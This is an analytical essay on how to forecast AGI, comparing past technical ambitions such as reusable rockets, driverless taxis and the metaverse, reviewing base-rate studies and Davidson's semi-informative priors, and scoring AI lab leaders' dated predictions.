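SpaceX planned to recover the booster from its first launch, in March 2006, by parachute, but the rocket failed within a minute. In December 2015 the company landed the booster of an orbital rocket, the Falcon 9, upright, and in March 2017 it flew a used one. Its founder, Elon Musk, put the development cost at about $1 billion. SpaceX had not set a firm public date, so it can't be called late, but success came about a decade after the first attempt. Some boosters have since flown more than thirty times. SpaceX still throws away the Falcon 9's upper stage, though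 Musk had originally hoped to reuse that too.

Landing a rocket booster was difficult, but SpaceX could experiment cheaply. A customer had already paid for each launch, and the rocket had usually done its job by the time SpaceX tried to land the booster. If the booster crashed, SpaceX lost something that every other company was dropping into the ocean anyway, and it could try again within months.

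Before SpaceX, NASA tried to make spaceflight cheap through reuse. In the early 1970s it sold Congress on the partly reusable Space Shuttle by promising dozens of flights a year, but the Shuttle flew only 135 times in thirty years, at enormous cost. In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, the European launch company, dismissed SpaceX's plans for cheap launches as a dream. The Shuttle's record supported that view, but SpaceX went on to make launches cheaper.

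Driverless cars took longer than almost everyone in the business expected. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could ride in one. Google's project, now a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public eight years later, in October 2020, but only in suburbs of Phoenix. Musk, who also runs Tesla, said in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla didn't carry its first robotaxi passengers until 2025.

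Waymo is now a real transport business. The public could use it in 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to regulators' data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so it isn't clear how profitable the rides are. The company is still growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in late October it was adding that much coverage in five areas within a week.

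Waymo has raised more than $25 billion, and several rivals failed after spending billions. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. A forecaster in 2016 would have done fairly well predicting that somebody would eventually run driverless taxis, but badly trusting any particular company's date.

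Brin's mistake is probably the most relevant one for AGI. He underestimated how much work remained in 2012, when Google's cars could already drive long distances on public roads. A car that can handle 99% of journeys still needs a driver, because the last 1% involves strange situations that engineers hadn't thought of. An AI system that does most of a job well may similarly be far from doing the whole job unsupervised.

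### From the metaverse to superintelligence

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta. To explain the change, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021) that the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets and glasses, would be the next version of the internet, and that the company would be "metaverse-first". He hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce.

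Reality Labs, the division responsible, lost roughly $88 billion between late 2020 and the middle of 2026, according to Whitfield's *Reality Labs Lost $4.62 Billion in Q2* (2026). It lost another $4.13 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $443 million (Output Lag, *Meta Quest headset sales are down*, 2026). That makes about $92 billion, although some of it went into smart glasses, which have sold much better than the headsets.

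Zuckerberg's deadline for a billion users is 2031, so he hasn't missed it, but Meta has retreated. In March 2026 it decided to remove Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, from its own headsets, then partly reversed the decision a few days later (Luna, 2026, *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*). Fortune (2026) reported a 10% cut to the division's workforce of about 15,000. Zuckerberg now says Meta will release new VR devices only when it has "major breakthroughs".

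Meta's retreat from the metaverse has not yet saved much money. Its Reality Labs division lost $19.2 billion in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*, and Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. Meta expects the loss to fall to about $15 billion in 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*.

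Meta built headsets and virtual worlds that worked, but few people wanted to spend their lives in them. Roytburg (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg rebranded Facebook for the metaverse*, attributes this to a lack of compelling things to do there and of any pressing reason to give up a phone or laptop. Meta's shares rose more than 4% when news of planned cuts came out in December 2025.

Meta's new grand aim is "personal superintelligence for everyone", and Zuckerberg described progress towards it in the company's results for the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) explains that Meta is moving investment out of Reality Labs to help pay for this. Meta expects to make capital investments of $135 billion to $145 billion this year, about one and a half times Reality Labs' total losses since 2020.

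Meta changed its name and lost $92 billion pursuing the metaverse, and it is hard to imagine a company showing more commitment to an aim. Zuckerberg clearly meant it, but it still didn't work. His commitment to superintelligence, however expensive, therefore can't be strong evidence that it is coming. A fair objection is that Meta changed direction because AI was working and the metaverse wasn't. In that case, the evidence is whatever convinced Meta that AI was working, and outsiders can examine much of that themselves.

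### What the successes had in common

Five features seem to help explain why some of these projects succeeded and others didn't. The ratings below are rough, and a historian of any one project could dispute several of them.

| Ambition | Result | Was the basic science known? | Was there a clear test? | Did failures teach quickly? | Did partial results earn money? | Did the sponsor stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
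| Apollo | Met on time | Yes | Yes | Fairly | No | Yes |
| Human genome | Met early | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reusable boosters | Met, with no firm date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | Met late | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Hardly | Some did |
| Supersonic airliner | Abandoned | Yes | Only for flight | No | No | No |
| Fusion power | Not met | Partly | Yes | No | No | On and off |
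| Simulated brain | Not met | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Metaverse | In retreat | Mostly | Partly | Yes | A little | Partly |

Having the science already worked out probably matters most for predicting a date. Von Braun could calculate how large a rocket he needed, and geneticists could calculate how many letters they had left to sequence. Nobody can do the same for AGI. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall fairly predictably as they add computing power and data, but they have no theory of how low the errors must go before the model can run a company or make a scientific discovery. Sceptics conclude that the labs are in Markram's position. Believers answer that the labs don't need a theory, because Waymo didn't have a theory of driving either, and that today's models already do many kinds of work, whereas Markram never produced a simulated brain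 that could do anything. That last difference is a big one, but the lack of a theory still makes any particular date for AGI hard to trust.

AGI also lacks a clear test. Everyone could see whether Neil Armstrong was on the Moon, but two reasonable people could disagree about whether an AI system was AGI. A sceptic will say this makes the goal hard to aim at and failure easy to hide, as with the brain simulation. A believer can say that the labs' newer goal of automating AI research is much easier to check, and that a technology can change the world before anyone agrees on what to call it. The believer's argument is a good reason to expect powerful AI of some kind, but it doesn't help much to predict when "AGI" will arrive.

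The most encouraging feature for the labs is how quickly they get feedback. They can test a new idea on a small model in days and release a new large model every few months, and millions of users then find its flaws. In this respect, their work is much more like landing boosters than building fusion reactors. Sceptics' best reply is that driverless cars were years late despite producing plenty of feedback every day, because engineers took longer to learn about rare problems than common ones. If the remaining obstacles to AGI involve work that takes months or years, such as running a long research project, feedback on them will be slow too.

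Partial results also earn money, which wasn't true of most of the projects in the table. Anthropic's revenue, for example, has been growing very fast. Believers can point out that AI companies, like SpaceX, get paid for each step and don't need a parliament to keep funding them. But a lab can get rich selling useful products without getting any closer to general intelligence. Expert systems made money in the 1980s and did not lead anywhere near AGI. So revenue is good evidence that the effort will continue, but weaker evidence that it will succeed.

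The last feature, whether the sponsors stay, depends partly on the others. The sums are so large that even the richest companies may struggle to keep paying without a return. Gerut cites an S&P Global analyst's estimates that technology companies will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter. A sceptic could also point to how quickly Meta lost interest in the metaverse. But AGI has many sponsors in more than one country, so it could survive the loss of a few, as driverless taxis survived the departure of Ford and General Motors.

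Based on these features, AGI looks most like driverless taxis did about ten years ago, when the science was incomplete but demonstrations were impressive, feedback was fast, and several rich companies were competing. If that comparison is right, somebody will probably build something that most people would call AGI, but later than the labs say and after some of the current competitors have given up. This is only one comparison, though, and AI has improved faster in the last two years than self-driving cars ever did.

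### Why eight cases can't give odds

People achieved four of the eight ambitions, if you include driverless taxis. But the list deliberately includes both successes and failures, and somebody else could easily make a list with one success or seven, so the proportion doesn't show that a project like AGI has a 50% chance.

Listing every case you can think of doesn't fix this either, because people remember some outcomes better than others. Suppose there have been 1,000 grand technical ambitions and 10% of them succeeded. If people still talk about 30% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, they will remember 30 successes and 45 failures, and think the success rate is 40%. If they instead talk about 5% of the successes and 30% of the failures, they will remember 5 successes and 270 failures, and think the rate is about 2%.

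People forget both successes and failures among grand technical projects. The Moon landing is famous, but few people know that in March 1961, two months before the Moon speech, Kennedy cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft on which the government had spent about 15 years and $1 billion. People tend to forget failures like that because there is nothing to see. Fusion is famous for being late, but hardly anyone outside the military remembers that the US Navy sent its first Polaris missile submarine on patrol in 1960, about three years ahead of the original schedule. Believers in AGI naturally think of Apollo and sceptics think of fusion, so both sides can argue from true examples.

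The five features have a similar problem. With only eight cases, it is easy to find patterns that mean nothing. If you gave each case a yes or a no by flipping a coin, there would be about a 7% chance that the flips matched the results, or their reverse, in at least seven cases. Among thirty such features, you would expect about two to match this well by luck, and you could probably think of a story to explain each one.

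Knowing how each project ended also makes it hard to judge the features fairly. If the Human Brain Project had worked, people would now say neuroscience had obviously been ready for it. If SpaceX had run out of money in 2014, the Shuttle would look like proof that reusing rockets doesn't pay. The features are still worth asking about, and the ones concerning known science and quick feedback make sense for reasons that don't depend on these eight cases. But they don't justify a percentage. That would require a much longer list of goals, including dull ones, written down before anyone knew which would succeed.

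## How often do announced technical goals succeed?

The success rate depends heavily on what you count. About 61% of large companies that set emissions targets for 2020 met them. Roughly 45% of a well-known set of technology forecasts for the year 2000 came true. Only about one big project in 200 finishes on time and on budget and delivers the promised benefits.

Nobody has a list of projects like AGI, so none of these figures is the success rate of such projects. The most direct attempt to estimate the probability of AGI from historical records is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignored everything AI systems could already do, so his figure is a starting point and becomes less useful as AI improves.

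### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a high-school textbook on decision-making. His team thought it needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert had just given an estimate close to everyone else's, but said that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

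The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from the details of its own plan. Lighthill had taken the outside view of AI's promises, which means judging a plan by how similar ones turned out. Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for confidently expecting your own project to go to plan while knowing that most projects like it have run late.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses. On average the students expected to need another 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Fewer than 30% finished by the date they had called most likely, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so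 the true average delay was longer.

Their guesses were still informative, because students who predicted a longer wait generally took longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. If you knew that theses in this department took about 1.6 times as long as students expected, you could multiply each guess by 1.6 and get a fairly good estimate. The same correction can't be assumed to work for a lab's AGI date, because nearly every student finishes a thesis eventually, and nobody knows whether the labs will ever build AGI.

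In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues got rid of the bias by asking students to connect their past experience to the task in front of them. Without that prompt, people tended to blame earlier delays on unusual events they didn't expect to happen again. A lab that says earlier AI projects failed for reasons that no longer apply is making the same kind of argument. The lab could still be right, since computers are millions of times faster than they were in the 1960s.

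Outsiders made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long the students would take. So you can't assume that sceptics of AGI are well calibrated just because they have no stake in the project.

### The odds founders give themselves

Company founders seem even more confident than students. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently started or bought a business. On average, they gave their own business an 8.1 in 10 chance of success, but gave businesses like theirs only 5.9. A third put their own chances at 10 in 10. About 68% thought their odds were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse.

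Earlier studies had found that fewer than half of new businesses lasted five years under the same owner. That comparison is a bit unfair, because a thriving shop that its owner sells also counts as not lasting. Cooper and colleagues didn't report how the businesses in their own study turned out. Most of them were shops and other small firms, and high-technology companies seemed to survive more often.

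The more useful result for judging the labs is that well-prepared founders were hardly more confident than badly prepared ones. Education, experience, starting capital and the other factors that Cooper and colleagues checked explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds of success founders gave themselves. Unlike the students' predictions, which gave some indication of how much work was left, a founder's confidence seems to have been little guide to that founder's prospects.

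### Big projects usually get built, but late

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. He and the journalist Dan Gardner summarised the results for the Next Big Idea Club, a book service, when they published *How Big Things Get Done*. Nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and delivered the expected benefits.

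A bridge that opens a year late falls outside the 0.5% even though it was built, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that 99.5% of big projects fail. Most projects in a database like this are things people already know how to build, such as railways, dams and power stations. The figures are therefore good evidence about schedules, budgets and promised benefits, but very weak evidence about whether something new is possible.

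Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects* (2021), a blog post on research into such projects, gives two common explanations for the overruns. One is the planning fallacy, which is an honest mistake, and the other is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters understate costs to win approval. The post also describes a remedy called reference class forecasting, which bases the initial estimate on how similar projects turned out. This works whether the promoters were lying or fooling themselves, so outsiders can use it to judge AI labs' aims without knowing whether the labs believe them.

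### The targets that disappeared

Organisations often stop mentioning goals they are going to miss, so a list of goals compiled later may omit failures and overstate the success rate. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, avoided this problem by starting from what companies had said years earlier. They found 1,041 companies that had told CDP, which collects climate data from businesses, about a long-term emissions target ending in 2020, and checked what happened to each target.

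- 633 companies (60.8%) met their target.
- 88 (8.5%) missed it.
- 320 (30.7%) never reported the outcome.

Among the companies that reported a result, 88% had succeeded. Some of the 320 that didn't report one had replaced their target with a more ambitious one, but many were probably going to miss. Jiang and colleagues estimated that 63% of those that had promised an absolute cut in emissions would have failed. If that share held for all 320, the overall success rate would be about 72%.

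When 2020 came, for example, the airline Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and the company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Companies had little reason to be more open. After announcing targets, they got better press and better environmental ratings. Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty from investors, the media or rating agencies for missing one. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, all of which the companies had admitted themselves. Shares in two of those companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by roughly 6% and 4% more than expected around the time of the news, so admitting the failure may have hurt them.

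The 61% isn't much use for forecasting AGI, because these companies chose their own targets and mostly knew how to reach them. But the study is a good warning that anyone who scores the labs' promises from their current websites will miss any that the labs have dropped or reworded, as Helion did with "net electricity".

### How accurate are technology forecasts?

Emissions targets don't require inventions, but researchers have also scored long lists of forecasts about new technology. Three of the best-known studies got very different results: *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), and *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018).

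| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967 | Eight experts agreed, on average, that it had happened by 2000 | About 45% overall; about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | Published forecasts that gave a year | The event came close to that year | 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead; 14% for longer ones |
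| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | A proven system existed somewhere in the world | "Quite high" accuracy |

The 14% and the "quite high" reflect different standards. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period in either direction, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would count as correct only if the event came within six years of 2020. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. One of their sample forecasts was that tank munitions would be laser-guided, and Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s.

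Kott and Perconti took the forecasts they studied from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. They left out vague forecasts and removed conditions such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the others, which ten senior Army scientists then judged. These choices were reasonable, but most of them probably raised the score.

Forecasts about computing did better than others in both of the older studies, which is mildly encouraging for the labs. But the best-rated predictions from 1967 included widespread business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, which mostly required existing technology to get cheaper and spread. AGI would be a new ability. The forecasts of computer chess and translation were also about computing, and both abilities arrived decades late.

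Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which suggests that adding ten years to every technology forecast would be a mistake. This doesn't contradict the research on the planning fallacy, which concerns people predicting their own work.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for studies on how reliable forecasts of ten years or more are, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he wonders whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated (50% confident) or badly overconfident (90% confident).

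Kahn and Wiener may be an example of terrible forecasting. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that the 100 innovations on their list were very likely by 2000. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to happen, which would make them hugely overconfident. He admits that the wording is ambiguous. It is also hard to say how difficult the list was, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations.

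### From "people are trying" to a probability

Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew little more than that a serious scientific field was trying to build it. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

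A simple way to answer is Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. You pretend that before the first year you had already seen one success and one failure. Your probability of success next year is then the share of successes among everything you have seen, real or imaginary. After 64 real failures, that is 1 in 66. The chance that the next 16 years fail too is

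65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

because everything in between cancels. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. The same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in its very first year and a 91% chance within ten years, and hardly any ambitious research works that quickly. So he replaced the 50% with a smaller number, the first-trial probability *p*, which is the chance you would have given the first year of work before it began. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year becomes

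1/(*n* + 1/*p*)

With his preferred *p* of 1/300, the chance starts at 1 in 300 and falls to 1 in 364 after 64 failures. The chance of 16 more failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or about 95.8%

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

In this calculation, researchers' long failure to build AGI hardly matters, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI must be far away. If you ignored the failures and kept the chance at 1 in 300 every year, you would get 5.2% instead of 4.2%. A *p* of 1/300 means you thought there was only an even chance of success within 299 years, so 64 years without it is no great surprise. Davidson concludes that anyone whose probability is much below 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

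The choice of *p* matters far more:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson chose *p* by comparing AGI with four kinds of event.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | What it implies for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Such fields have often succeeded; his 11 examples took a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
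| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | There may be ten, and he expects fewer than one every 20 years to arrive | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transform work and society | History has perhaps two examples | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians had solved about one in 170 each year | About 1/170 |

He thinks the ambitious technologies are the most relevant class and the conjectures the least relevant, although the conjectures have the best data. He also calls all four arguments fairly weak. For instance, the 11 examples are all successes, so their median of 75 years leaves out every field that never reached its goal. His cautious estimate of 1/300 is partly an attempt to correct for this. It implies a 25% chance of success within a century of work.

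A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced the work, suggested that the same prior should apply to mind reading, or to medicine that extends lives faster than people age. This is a good test of the prior, because if you gave 50 such inventions the same 4% chance, you would expect two of them by 2036. Davidson anticipated the problem, so he included the transformative technologies of 2020 as a limit on *p*. But he had to guess how many there were, and he puts little weight on the exact figure.

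### More researchers and bigger computers

Counting years treats 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same as 2020, when tens of thousands did, so Davidson also counted effort. In one version, each attempt is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. This would give the same answer as counting years if AI had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. Davidson estimated from the number of published papers that it had grown by about 11% a year, which means more attempts per year and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to about 8%.

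In another version, each attempt is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This version gives a higher estimate, about 15%, partly because computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. The estimate is also higher because Davidson gives half the weight in this version to the idea that older computers were too small, in which case the failures before about 2000 are very weak evidence.

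The computing version also depends on how much labs will spend. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the cautious assumption was out of date within about two years. The aggressive assumption raises one of his central results from 7% to 13%.

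Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each way of counting and the last 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI before 2020, which produced his overall estimate of 8%. The estimate ranged from 1% under more sceptical choices to 18% under more generous ones. His central figure for 2100 was only 20%.

These numbers are the best available estimate of how likely the labs are to succeed, given only that they are trying. A mission statement shouldn't raise that estimate, because the labs' effort is already included in it.

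Some people doubt the method has any value. Epoch AI's visual guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), explains that Davidson models AI research as a series of separate attempts, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. One reader commenting on a copy of the guide on the forum LessWrong called the approach "useless", objecting that research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability.

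Nobody made a distinct attempt at AGI in 1956 that might have worked, but you can restate the assumption without mentioning trials. A *p* of 1/300 amounts to a 14% chance of AGI in the first 50 years and 25% in the first 100, and people can argue about whether those figures are reasonable. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

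### Which past cases are like AGI?

Choosing a comparison is a general difficulty with the outside view, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. The logician John Venn pointed out in the 19th century that every person or event belongs to indefinitely many classes. For example, a fifty-year-old man with tuberculosis can be grouped with other fifty-year-olds, other men or other tuberculosis patients, and each group has a different death rate.

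AGI is at least as hard to classify. You could call it a big engineering project, a new business, a corporate target, a scientific goal or a piece of software. The choice matters a lot even within Flyvbjerg's database, where the average cost overrun is about 1% for solar power, 73% for IT projects and 157% for the Olympic Games.

Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher of science, suggested estimating an event's probability from the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. This is good advice for a tuberculosis patient's prognosis, but the narrowest class for AGI is attempts to build AGI, which amount to one long attempt that is still going on. A class wide enough to provide decent statistics would include things like mathematical conjectures, which have little in common with AGI except difficulty.

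Davidson used several classes and gave more weight to the ones that seem more similar, which is probably the best anyone can do. But the weights come from his judgement, and he says that someone else could reasonably choose a *p* three times higher or lower, so an outside view of AGI is much less objective than an outside view of a railway.

### Six years later

Suppose someone repeats the basic calculation at the end of 2026 and judges that nobody has built AGI yet. There would then be 70 failed years, with ten remaining until 2036. The chance of AGI by then would be 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%, mostly because less time is left.

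This is an odd result, because AI improved enormously between 2020 and 2026. Davidson's person in isolation would learn only that six more years had passed without AGI. Counting computing power instead of years wouldn't fix this, because the extra computing done in that time would add many more failures.

Davidson said plainly that his figures exclude evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how much computing AGI might need and what AI researchers expect. He noted that his method is of little use when such evidence is strong. You wouldn't use a reference class to estimate the next iPhone's release date if Apple had already announced it. His method also can't account for a goal being obviously far off. For someone sure in 2021 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

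It makes sense to combine a prior like this with the evidence it leaves out. The next table shows Davidson's low, central and high estimates after updating on observed progress, using three possible likelihood ratios.

| Davidson's prior | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 | After a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 8% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 18% | 69% | 96% | 99.5% |

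Two people who start at 1% and 18% will still disagree a lot if the evidence from progress is weak, but very strong evidence will bring them close together, whichever reference class each chose.

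## How accurate have the lab leaders' dated predictions been?

Lab leaders have predicted fairly well what AI systems would soon be able to do, although their dates have often been too early. They have done worse at predicting AGI. Two of the dates given by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have passed without it, and most of the other leaders' dates are still in the future.

Their predictions are still worth checking, because they may draw on what the labs' newest systems can do, which Davidson's prior leaves out.

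### Eighteen predictions

The table lists 18 well-known predictions in the order people made them. They aren't a random sample, so the share that came true isn't a fair estimate of how often lab leaders are right.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011, repeated since | About even odds of human-level AGI by 2028 | End of 2028 | Open |
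| Elon Musk, xAI | July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | None | Open |
| Altman | January 2025 | In 2025 AI agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Partly met |
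| Altman | January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | March 2025 | In twelve months AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
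| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2035 | Open |
| Altman | June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met |
| Altman | October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have an "intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman | October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
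| Hassabis | January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | End of 2030 | Open |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and "no later than next year" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | "60%+" chance that an AI model fully trains its own successor | End of 2028 | Open |
| Altman | August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | End of 2026 | Open |

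Seven of these predictions now have an outcome. Two came true, one partly came true and four failed. All four failures were Musk's or Amodei's. Altman had none, partly because of his wording. He said only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so he could have denied being wrong if none had.

Some of the ratings are debatable, including the one for Altman's claim about agents, which VentureBeat covered when he made it. Programmers started handing a lot of work to coding agents in 2025, but it is hard to show that agents materially changed what most companies produced. *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), from the anonymous website Intelligibberish, gave the claim 4 out of 10 for much the same reason. The prediction about novel insights was a clearer success, since AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026.

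### AGI dates that move and AGI dates that don't

In July 2020 Musk told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. When asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year." According to Intelligibberish, he later moved the date to 2026 and gave Grok 5, a planned xAI model, a 10% chance of achieving AGI. In January 2026 he said in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or of 2027 at the latest. His forecasts for Tesla's robotaxis slipped in much the same way, so his AI dates probably reflect his forecasting habits more than the state of AI.

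Legg's forecast has hardly moved. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that his estimates for human-level AGI had a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. He said he was leaving them unchanged. In 2023 and again in late 2025 he gave even odds for 2028. By then he was talking about "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a fairly low bar.

Keeping the same odds for that long implies that Legg saw encouraging evidence along the way. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Suppose he also gave it a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. When 2025 ended without AGI, he should have lowered the 2028 figure to 15/65, or 23%, unless he had learned something encouraging in the meantime. To stay at 50%, he must have thought that the progress since 2011 was about 3.3 times as likely if AGI was coming by 2028 as if it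 wasn't. That doesn't seem unreasonable, given how much AI improved.

Hassabis has been almost as steady. He has said that DeepMind's founders expected in 2010 that AGI would take about twenty years. In 2023 he thought it might be within a decade, in April 2025 he said five to ten years, and in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade. His estimates shortened over that period mainly because 2030 was getting closer.

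A predicted date that gets closer as the years pass is more credible than one that the forecaster keeps postponing, because they at least think the work is on schedule. Such a forecast can still be wrong, as Simon's twenty-year forecast from 1960 was, even though its date also got closer every year.

Altman's dates are harder to follow because he keeps changing what he is predicting. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which would mean March 2030 if he meant 2,000 and June 2038 if he meant 5,000. In January 2025 he said AGI would probably come during the current presidential term. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him saying he would be "very surprised" if there weren't models by 2030 that could do things people can't. Computers can already do some things people can't, so he presumably meant something more advanced, but he didn't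 say what.

His latest prediction has the closest deadline. He told TIME in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. He also said he expected Astra, then about to be released, to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". Since OpenAI decides what it calls AGI, the AGI prediction could come true even if no outsider agrees that AGI has arrived.

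### Who writes the code?

Amodei's prediction about code is the most useful failure in the table because it was fairly specific and people checked it. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said AI was three to six months from writing 90% of the code and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

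Seven months later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, concluded that the prediction had failed, even when generously read as being about Anthropic alone. AI was writing about 90% of the code on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but the average across the company was more like 50%.

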